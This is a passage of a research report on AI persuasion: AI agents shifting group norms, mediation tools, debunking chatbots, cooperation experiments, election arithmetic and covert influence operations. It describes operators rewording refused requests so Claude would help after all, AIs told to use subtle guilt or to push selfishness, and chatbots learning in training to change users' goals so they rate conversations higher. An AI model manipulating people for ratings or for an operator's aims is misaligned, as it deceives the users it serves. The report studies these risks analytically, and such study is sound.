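With three AI agents, the group settled on the kind of description people favoured, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, it settled on the agents' style, using words such as "triangle" and "square", and people said they agreed less with the result. People were generally less willing to copy a partner they believed to be an AI, but this reluctance disappeared with 18 agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues think the agents were influential because they were similar to one another and consistent from round to round. So AI agents may be able to change a group's norm without arguing for anything.

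The participant numbers imply that each row of the table covers only one group, so the differences between rows could reflect who happened to be in each group. The published significance tests don't rule this out, because they treat participants as independent even though they had spent 40 rounds copying each other.

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, came closer to measuring perceived norms. Their participants saw statements by their neighbours in a 25-position network about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. They picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to reflect the group's view. After eight rounds, opinions were less divided in a half-human, half-Grok network (0.20 on an index of polarisation) than in an all-human one (0.45). The mixed network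 became less divided partly because statements denying the link disappeared, which would be worrying if the agents had been promoting a false claim. But the researchers ran each of these two networks only once. They ran the all-Grok network 21 times, and even then the 95% interval for its average ranged from 0.22 to 0.49.

*Why people follow a group of agents.* Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because those others seem to know something, from normative influence, where people follow others to fit in. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports that earlier research found artificial agents to have reliable informational influence but inconsistent normative influence.

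*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a chat experiment with 127 people in the UK and US. Participants changed their opinions on factual questions fastest when all three AI agents in the chat disagreed with them. Opinions on questions of value changed less, and the changes were less consistent. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected they were coordinating and became more attached to their original view. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments, because people who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments than those who faced one.

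Other results conflict. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) reports that several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and that people felt pressure to conform to the agents. But in the consensus games of *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, AI agents were six times less likely than humans to change another player's mind. None of these experiments asked people to take a costly action after seeing a crowd of agents take it, so they show at most that AI can change what a group says or seems to believe.

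### What simulations add

Simulations can cover whole networks, but their results depend on the rules that researchers give the simulated people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) modelled what happens when a growing share of users let a language model edit their posts. In a simulation using the structure of a real social network, average opinion started out against abortion and stayed there without AI. It became more favourable as more users adopted the tool, because the model's edits leaned slightly that way. Nobody in the simulation was trying to persuade anyone, so the result resembles Altman's worry about unintended influence.

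Some simulations use language models in place of people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that groups of these models form conventions and that committed minorities can overturn them, as in Centola's experiment, but calls the method unreliable. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested the method directly. The researchers showed people three messages from their peers and recorded their opinions before and after. They then gave language models each person's characteristics and initial opinion and asked them to respond as that person would, which the models did poorly. So if a simulated crowd tips when the committed minority reaches 25%, that is only weak evidence that a real crowd would do the same.

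### Why thresholds rarely predict real movements

People respond more to some people than to others. In Granovetter's example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a woman with a threshold of 50% is deciding whether to join. If 15 of her 20 friends are rioting and she counts each friend twice, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. But friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team added friendships to simulations of a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter. An AI persona that nobody knows lacks a friend's extra influence, and most experiments on conventions don't test the effect of friendship because they pair strangers at random.

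Workers who agree to strike rely on each other not to go back to work. An AI can tell them that 600 colleagues have promised to strike, but they have to believe the AI and trust those colleagues to keep their promise. The model also assumes that a bigger crowd always makes joining more attractive, but a bigger crowd can encourage free riding. Someone who sees 10,000 people already marching may decide that the march doesn't need them.

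*Repression.* Governments and employers can raise thresholds by punishing participants, and punishing whoever goes first takes the least effort. In the crowd of 100, arresting that person prevents the riot. Records of people's chats about a planned protest could also help the authorities find those most willing to start one. Governments can use the same persuasive methods as movements. Centola and colleagues cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members anonymously steer online discussions towards national pride and away from shared grievances.

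*Rival campaigns.* Two opposing campaigns can change participation even when their average effect on thresholds is zero. Suppose that, in the earlier population with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, where participation stops at 4%, one campaign lowers the thresholds of a random half by three points and its rival raises those of the other half by three. The average stays the same, but more people now have very low thresholds, and participation rises to nearly 100%. A rival that concentrated on the few people prepared to act first could instead stop the movement with very little effort.

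Organisers can't normally find out how many people have a threshold of 3%. Even if they knew the distribution of thresholds across a whole city, chance would affect who turned up. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, 37% of them would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would stop at one rioter. Andreoni and colleagues (2021) did predict tipping points in laboratory experiments from measurable features of a group, but they controlled what participants stood to gain and lose.

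Movements may therefore give up just short of success. Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24% sees little effect and can't tell how close it is. A chatbot could ask thousands of people how many others would have to join before they would join too. Kuran's work gives a reason to doubt their answers, especially where an honest answer could get them arrested.

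## Using AI to find and advance shared goals

A chatbot can ask thousands of workers what they want from a strike, as well as when they would join it. In most experiments so far, researchers chose the aim before the conversation began. Real groups often have no agreed aim, are divided by a false rumour, or agree on an aim but can't get everyone to contribute. Researchers have built AI systems for each of these problems, including some that never argue for a position.

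### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for statements that a divided group will endorse. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, tested it with 5,734 UK adults, usually in groups of five. A question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 took about 15 minutes:

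1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate "group statements" from the opinions.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. People rank these for themselves, then privately criticise the winner.
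6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the group votes again.
7. Everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up from DeepMind, that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to winning people's endorsement. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't. Statement A supports the change, B opposes it, and C proposes trying it in local elections first. If the model predicts that the three would rank the statements A, C, B and the two would rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by three votes to two. If it instead predicts that just one of the three would put C first, C beats both A and B by three to two.

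A different voting rule could produce a different winner from the same opinions. A rule based only on the least satisfied member would choose C in both cases, because nobody ranks it last. DeepMind tried such a rule in an earlier system. Rules that compare how strongly people feel may reward exaggeration, which is one argument for using rankings.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator and received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include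 the minority's view.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI reduced negative emotion in live disputes more than novice human mediators did. They found only marginal evidence that it also helped people reach deals that were better for both sides. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) made a harder comparison, with professional mediators, using a dispute between roommates. It reports that an AI prepared people for mediation about as well as the professionals did, judging by what participants said shortly afterwards.

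The Habermas Machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage on one side from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Scores rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the procedure may explain more of the effect than the AI does.

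The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike real assemblies, this one did not hear from experts, and the AI cannot check facts. If all five members of a group believe the same falsehood, it may well end up in their statement.

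### AI in live discussions

Searches of preprints up to November 2026 found no independent replication of the Habermas Machine experiments. Most newer studies have instead tested a chatbot that joins a group's discussion as it happens.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind study, had 879 people in groups of three decide how to divide real donations among charities, with five minutes to talk in each round. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although people preferred having one. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation.

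A chatbot helped groups find the correct answer in one experiment. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three made a hiring decision in which each member had information that the others lacked. The AI did not know who the best candidate was. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued against the emerging view. With the AI, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. If a third of the groups had no AI, the 95% interval for that gain runs from roughly 7 to 41 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

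The two results are compatible. A hiring group tends to reach the right answer when its members pool what they know, and a chatbot can prompt them to do so. But people who disagree about whether famine relief matters more than conservation may have no more information to share. Five minutes is also very short, whereas people using the Habermas Machine had time to write.

Such systems also need people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, an assembly no longer represents the public, even if its software is fair. *Habermolt* (2026) points out another limit, which is that an AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate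 on people's behalf. That would save time, but people who never hear the other side's arguments have little reason to change their minds.

### Correcting rumours after an attack

A false belief can prevent agreement even among people who want the same thing. Within a week of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, half of Americans had heard the claim that the shooting was staged, and 11% believed it. AI had already talked people out of older conspiracy theories, but it could draw on years of published rebuttals, which aren't available just after an attack, when hardly anyone knows what happened.

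Costello and colleagues tested DebunkBot, their chatbot built on Google's Gemini models, 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held, or leaned towards, a conspiracy theory about one of these events. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to discuss the theory with DebunkBot. Of the rest, some read a list of 15 sourced facts and the others debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversations about the theories averaged seven minutes.

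| Effect of DebunkBot (points out of 100) | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory, compared with the chat about pets | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief in the person's own theory, compared with the fact sheet | −5.6 | −6.5 |
| Belief that there was a cover-up, compared with the chat about pets | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| Belief that there was a cover-up, compared with the fact sheet | −3.2 | −5.9 |

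New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* repeats Cornell University's claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The fact sheet lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, so a small change in that figure would change the ratio a great deal. On the question about a cover-up in the Trump case, the chatbot was less than twice as effective as the fact sheet.

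The chatbot adapted to how much was known. After the assassination attempt on Trump, it relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on questions and advice not to jump to conclusions. It also made a serious mistake in 34 conversations after Kirk's death by claiming that he had not been murdered. Most of these were with people who held no conspiracy theory, and excluding these conversations barely changed the immediate results, but a public service that made such errors would quickly start spreading rumours itself.

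There is little good evidence that one conversation with an AI protects people against conspiracy theories about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among the 270 original believers who answered a new survey, those who had talked to DebunkBot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment is stronger evidence because it was larger, with 872 people, and preregistered. It found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for who had returned for the follow-up.

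*Just the Facts* (2026) examined why such conversations work against conspiracy theories in general. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed the AI's persuasive purpose, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Disclosing the AI's purpose therefore seems to make debunking very little less effective. But these experiments measured individual beliefs, and a group whose members have each dropped a false theory may still disagree about what to do.

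### Helping people cooperate

Bots can help people reach a shared goal without saying anything to them. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had 4,000 people play a game in networks of 20, in which everyone had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Groups can get stuck when every player has made the best choice available locally but a clash remains somewhere in the network. The researchers added three simple bots to some networks and had them occasionally choose at random, which could get a stuck group moving again. They found that slightly random bots in central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%. The players all wanted the same outcome, so the experiment did not test whether bots can overcome free riding.

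*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder problem, in which each player gained by leaving cooperation to others. In groups of 16, a player who cooperated paid 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.10. Someone with four neighbours therefore paid 0.20 to give them 0.40 in total. An AI "social planner", trained on simulated players, watched everyone's choices and recommended which links between players to make or break, but players could refuse.

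Cooperation started at about 70% across all the groups. After 15 rounds it was 77.7% with the planner and 42.8% in networks that never changed. It was 57.0% with random recommendations, so part of the benefit came from any change of partners, and 61.2% with a simple rule that separated cooperators from everyone else. The planner tended to move people who refused to cooperate into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than cast them out. It could do this because it had data on every player's last move, which would require a lot of surveillance to collect in a workplace or a town.

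A bot that sets a good example does not seem to be enough to keep people cooperating. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that people's contributions to a common pot fell over ten rounds even in groups with a bot that always contributed.

Language models can also use argument. For *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play a game about preventing a flood. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If a group's contributions averaged at least six tokens per player, everyone kept the rest of their tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that they would all lose everything for that round. In some groups, players stated a contribution, talked to an AI that urged them to give more or less, and then made their final decision. Some versions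 of the AI tailored their arguments to how selfish or generous a player had been in an earlier test.

| What players met before deciding | Rounds in which the group reached the target (out of 5) | Average contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| A fixed message urging larger contributions | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| AI urging cooperation | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| AI urging cooperation, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 |
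| AI urging selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| AI urging selfishness, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The cooperative AI's effect faded after the first round, while the selfish AI's lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the two AIs had unequal tasks. Groups without an AI already gave more than the six tokens per person they needed, which left the cooperative AI little to improve. The selfish AI also asked for bigger changes, typically two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one usually asked for one more. Whatever the cause, the selfish AI's more lasting effect would still be useful to someone who wanted to break up a group's cooperation.

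People also cooperate readily with an AI itself. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people repeatedly played a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. One chat beforehand raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. People tended to match a human partner's behaviour but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. This AI rarely cheated first, so they lost little by trusting it, but a less reliable AI could exploit that trust.

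In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) raise the further concern that machine help can suppress cooperative norms people already have. Neighbours who let an app settle every parking dispute may get out of the habit of giving way to one another.

### Moving people towards a good end

Even when a group shares a goal, an AI that helps advance it may tilt the outcome without anyone noticing. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. If residents divided a £1 million town budget this way, a shift of that size would move £55,000. Parisi and colleagues also found that participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI was influencing the result, so their satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

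People who chair meetings also bias them, through whom they call on and how they sum up. But their biases differ, so some will cancel out across a thousand meetings, whereas a single model chairing all of them would bias each one in the same direction.

An open procedure makes this easier to catch. Tessler and colleagues (2026) argue for making the vote-counting step an explicit part of the design, so that anyone can see how much weight it gives different people. Organisers could also compare the rankings the system predicted with the rankings people actually gave. Neither check covers the drafting, so neither would reveal that the model had left out a proposal that could have won. Publishing all the candidate statements and letting members add their own would help.

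A statement that everyone endorses may also leave out what matters most to the weaker side. Landlords and tenants might agree that repairs should be prompt but say nothing about rent. The Habermas Machine did well on one measure of this problem. Dissenters made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. However, people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

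Some critics object to the pursuit of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of a continuing disagreement. That is true of a carefully written statement, but a system scored on approval can score higher by leaving out whatever people would argue about.

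A right to dissent is a better protection. Members could publish a minority statement beside the main one, or refuse to endorse either, and organisers could report how many did. Pol.is, an older online tool, avoids the problem by having people vote on one another's statements and mapping where they divide. A group cannot decide what to do next from a map of disagreement alone, so if it has to act, it will still need a vote or a compromise.

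People may share a goal and still object to how someone moved them towards it. Møller and colleagues instructed their cooperative AI to influence players "subtly" and to use "subtle guilt about disappointing the team" with generous players. Those players may well have wanted to prevent the flood and earned slightly more as a result. By the definitions used in this field, pressure that degrades someone's reasoning harms their autonomy even when they benefit from the result.

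One test of a persuasive method is whether people would still accept it if they knew about it. A group could agree in advance to let an AI remind its members of their pledges, as people hire a trainer to nag them. That consent would not cover members who voted against it, or methods that nobody had described. Passing the test need not make a campaign much less effective. Debunking works even when people know its purpose, and in the petition experiments the gentler techniques got nearly as many signatures as the best one.

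The test is harder to apply to facts in the days after an attack. Investigators still knew very little when DebunkBot was instructed to argue against conspiracy theories, and some conspiracies turn out to be real. An AI that tells people what is still unknown is easier to defend than one that insists there was no plot.

There is a good case for holding persuasive AI to stricter rules than human campaigners follow, starting with a ban on hiding its purpose. Defenders of AI persuasion can fairly point out that human campaigners use guilt, flattery and selected facts every day, and that few people want to ban them. But a union organiser who shames a colleague into striking loses pay too, and has to face that colleague if the strike fails. She can also talk to only so many people, who can ask around about whether to trust her. An AI risks nothing and can put the same pressure on thousands of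 workers in one evening.

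## Persuasion for the aims of those who build or deploy AI

A campaign or company usually chooses its aim before anyone talks to its chatbot. If the chatbot persuades people better than a rival's volunteers do, the campaign gains an advantage unrelated to the merits of its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways this could concentrate influence.

One risk is that the most capable systems will go to whoever can pay for them, such as large companies, well-funded campaigns and governments, which already spend heavily on shaping opinion. Because AI out-persuaded experts as well as laypeople, these organisations could use it to replace professional persuaders in text campaigns.

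The other is control by developers, which matters even if every campaign can use the best models. A developer whose model will argue for a new airport but not against it has taken a side. Developers already differ in what their models will argue. When researchers told four models to promote conspiracy theories, three usually complied and GPT-5.2 usually didn't. Few people would object to that refusal, but a developer could restrict what its model argues about a referendum in the same way.

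### A contest between two campaigns

Imagine an election with a million voters and two candidates, A and B. Each campaign has a chatbot that reaches 5% of voters. Among the voters it reaches, A's chatbot raises A's share of the vote by 10 percentage points, while B's weaker one raises B's share by 6. The net shift towards A is

(0.05 × 10) − (0.05 × 6) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 percentage points,

or 2,000 votes. Each of these voters adds a vote to A and takes one from B, so the gap between the candidates changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That decides the election only if A would otherwise have lost by less. Some elections are that close: George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Timing matters too. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote and faded as much as those in the contest with experts, the 0.2 points would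 shrink to about 0.03.

| Situation | A's reach and effect | B's reach and effect | Net shift towards A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the better system | 5%, 10 points | 5%, 6 points | 0.2 |
| Equal systems, equal reach | 5%, 10 points | 5%, 10 points | 0 |
| B has the weaker system but twice the reach | 5%, 10 points | 10%, 6 points | −0.1 |
| Equal systems, A has four times the reach | 20%, 10 points | 5%, 10 points | 1.5 |
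| The only available model refuses to argue for B | 5%, 10 points | 5%, 0 points | 0.5 |

B could cancel out A's better system by reaching 8.3% of voters instead of 5%. Reach probably varies more than persuasiveness in practice, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes of digital content in general. Reach also matters more when both sides have better technology. If A reaches 20% of voters and B reaches 5%, A gains 0.9 points when both have the weaker system and 1.5 when both have the stronger one.

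### Small campaigns and rival persuaders

The paper also makes the opposite case, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. By the same arithmetic, cheap AI helps a small campaign most when its rival already has skilled persuaders. Suppose the large campaign already employs people as persuasive as the stronger system, while the small one relies on volunteers only as persuasive as the weaker system. Giving the small campaign the stronger system cuts its rival's net gain from 1.7 points to 1.5. But if both campaigns start with volunteers and both switch to AI, the large campaign's net gain rises from 0.9 to 1.5. A small campaign could also use AI to hold more conversations than its volunteers could manage, if enough people reply.

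Small campaigns can also improve the answers general-purpose chatbots give about them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the race. This was an inexpensive way to serve his own campaign and inform voters. Larger campaigns can hire consultants to do the same, so any advantage to small ones may not last.

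Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out, as they do in the table when they have equal systems and equal reach. The contest with human experts didn't test this, because nobody in it heard from both sides. A voter who hears two persuasive chatbots might end up where they started, dismiss both, or side with whichever spoke last. If the campaigns reach different people, a net shift of zero could mean that 5,000 voters moved towards A and another 5,000 towards B. And in a protest or strike, where people wait for others to join, campaigns that cancel out on average can still change how many people take part.

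AI gives voters many factual claims, but whether they come away better informed depends on the model and on what the conversation replaces. Some models in the contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A chatbot that is right most of the time may be better than a misleading leaflet but not better than a good newspaper.

### Kunievsky's model of cheap persuasion

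A government has to win support for each new policy. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine how governments would shape public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. The paper contains no data on real governments.

In Kunievsky's model, the ruling elite prefers one of two policies in each period, depending on circumstances, and can't be sure which it will prefer next time. It can enact a policy only if at least half of the public supports it. The elite can pay to change the level of support, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change, so shifting 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as shifting 10%. The elite may be selfish or public-spirited. Kunievsky calls a society polarised when opinion is evenly split, whether or not the two sides dislike each other.

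An invented example with two periods shows the mechanism. Suppose that getting its way is worth £4 million to the elite each time, and that shifting a share x of the public costs £100x² million. At present, 65% of people support the policy the elite wants, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next time. It would then have to bring support down from 65% to 50%, which would cost

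100 × 0.15² = £2.25 million.

If it spends £0.25 million now to lower support to 60%, it still gets the result it wants today, and the later shift would cost only £1 million. Its expected spending falls from £1.125 million (half of £2.25 million) to £0.75 million (£0.25 million plus half of £1 million).

The elite pays to weaken support for a policy it favours because a narrow majority is cheaper to reverse. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull" and proves that, in his model, an elite with no rival never moves opinion away from an even split. Cheaper persuasion strengthens the pull. If support starts at 75%, the elite in the example does best to leave it there, but if persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would push support down to about 67%.

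Competition can reverse this. Kunievsky adds a second elite that takes turns in power with the first and always wants the opposite policy. An even split is now dangerous for the first elite, because the rival can cheaply overturn its policy. If the first elite raises support to 70%, reversing that majority would cost the rival £4 million, as much as the rival would gain, so the rival leaves opinion alone. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because circumstances may change, and the majority would then favour the policy the rival wants.

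Cheaper persuasion makes a semi-lock harder to achieve. At a quarter of the original price, the first elite would need 90% support to deter its rival, and below 16% of that price, even unanimous support wouldn't be enough. Kunievsky's simulations over many periods also show opinion moving towards an even split when persuasion is very cheap. With rival elites, then, cheaper persuasion could produce either broader agreement or deeper division, depending on how cheap it becomes.

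The result for a single elite depends heavily on the assumption that leaders don't know what they will want. If the chance of a change were 5% instead of 50%, the elite in the example would lower support from 65% by less than one point. Parties rarely switch sides on issues such as abortion, so they would have little reason to guard against a switch in this way. The model also lets only the party in power change opinion, which fits a government that tightly controls the media better than an election in which both sides campaign at once. Much of the cost of persuading people outside experiments comes from reaching them, and AI may do little to reduce it.

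### Slanted assistants

Developers of popular assistants already reach many people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how such assistants handle politics by having scripted users ask them the same questions. The users differed only in their randomly assigned political identity. On contested topics, GPT consistently accommodated the user's politics, while Gemma, a Google model, almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without accommodating them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

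The audit also compared two versions of Grok. The newer one, Grok 4.3, had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The audit can't show whether the developer intended this change. It also can't show whether the answers would change anyone's mind, because its users were scripts, not real people. An assistant that agrees with everybody may entrench the views people already have, whereas one that consistently leans one way could move many people in the same direction.

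A model's lean can also affect campaigns that give the model their own instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice assistants, found that the assistants were most persuasive when told to argue for the position the model already favoured. Two campaigns could therefore rent the same model on the same terms, and one could get an effect of 10 points and the other 6. Developers can change a model's lean through fine-tuning, but it may also come from the training data without anyone choosing it.

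AI writing tools could spread a slant to people who never use them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, and examines how this affects how readers see writers and their views. If a tool nudges every draft slightly in one direction, readers may misjudge what other people think. In the simulation of AI-edited posts about abortion, small edits of this kind shifted average opinion.

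Warning people that a model is politically biased makes it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested this in an experiment where an AI tried to correct misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with a light warning and by 0.86 with a heavier one, so the warnings reduced the change by 22% and 28%. Such warnings may protect people from a slanted assistant, but a politician could also use them to discredit an accurate one.

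### Covert operations

People running covert influence operations have used ordinary commercial models. The most detailed descriptions come from the developers that banned them, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (all 2026). Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (least impact) to 6 (most impact).

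| Who ran it | What the AI did | Known reach (Breakout Scale rating, if given) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Built tools to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts, and rewrote news | No evidence that it spread into real communities (2) | Anthropic |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Wrote articles, captions and broadcast scripts | The outlets' existing audiences; one matching post had about 2,000 views | Anthropic |
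| People working for three Iranian state institutions | Planned campaigns, invented personas and adapted official bulletins | Sympathetic channels on several platforms (3) | Anthropic |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting the Awami League party | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several platforms, with no evidence of a wider audience (3) | Anthropic |
| A network defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Wrote news articles and comments | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, but some articles in regional news outlets (low 4) | OpenAI |
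| An operator, probably in Russia, writing about African politics | Wrote posts and long articles | About 3,000 followers on one page, and articles on African news sites (low 4) | OpenAI |
| Operators, very probably in Russia, promoting a supposed think tank | Wrote posts and replies | Few views for most posts; linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each (low 3) | OpenAI |

Neither company measured whether anyone changed their mind, and even the view counts may include views from fake accounts. The Malaysian platform let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Anthropic also found a network with about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts.

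An operation's existing audience seems to have mattered more than its use of AI. In one Russian-linked case, an operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that AI helps most when an organisation already has an audience, as Russian state media do.

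Most of these operations used AI to write posts or manage accounts, so they provide little evidence about persuasion through conversation. A romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia is more relevant. Paid advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and scammers later used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

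A model's refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, they reworded the requests and kept building. Competition between developers limits the power that any one of them has over political argument, but it also lets people running covert operations switch to another developer's model.

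The low reach of these operations is only weak evidence that covert persuasion by AI is harmless. Developers can see how people use their own models but know much less about how people use other models, and they choose which cases to publish. They also can't report operations they fail to detect, and those that pass for ordinary public opinion may be among the hardest to find.

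## How training can reward a system for changing people

A chatbot can start changing what people want even if nobody has given it a cause to promote. This can be a side effect of training if the developer rewards replies that leave people satisfied and measures that satisfaction after the conversation.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help them get fit enough to run ten kilometres. If it gives them a demanding plan, they rate the conversation 6 out of 10. If it instead persuades them that a daily stroll is all the exercise they need, their new goal is easy to meet, and they rate the conversation 9.

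| What the chatbot does | Rating by the person's original wish | Rating the person gives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with the run | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades them that a stroll is enough | 2 | 9 |

The developer sees only the right-hand column. Training favours highly rated replies, so the chatbot ends up recommending strolls, even if it has no concept of persuasion. If 1 in 20 of its early replies happens to lower someone's ambitions, those replies score 9 against an average of 6.15, and training makes them more common.

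Influence may also raise ratings only after a delay. Suppose the person resents being talked out of running and rates that first conversation 1, but rates every later one 9. After two conversations, persuasion has earned 10 points and helping with the run has earned 12. After three, persuasion has earned 19 and helping 18. A system that learns to maximise its total over many conversations therefore has a stronger incentive to change people than one that learns from each conversation separately.

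### Which wishes should count

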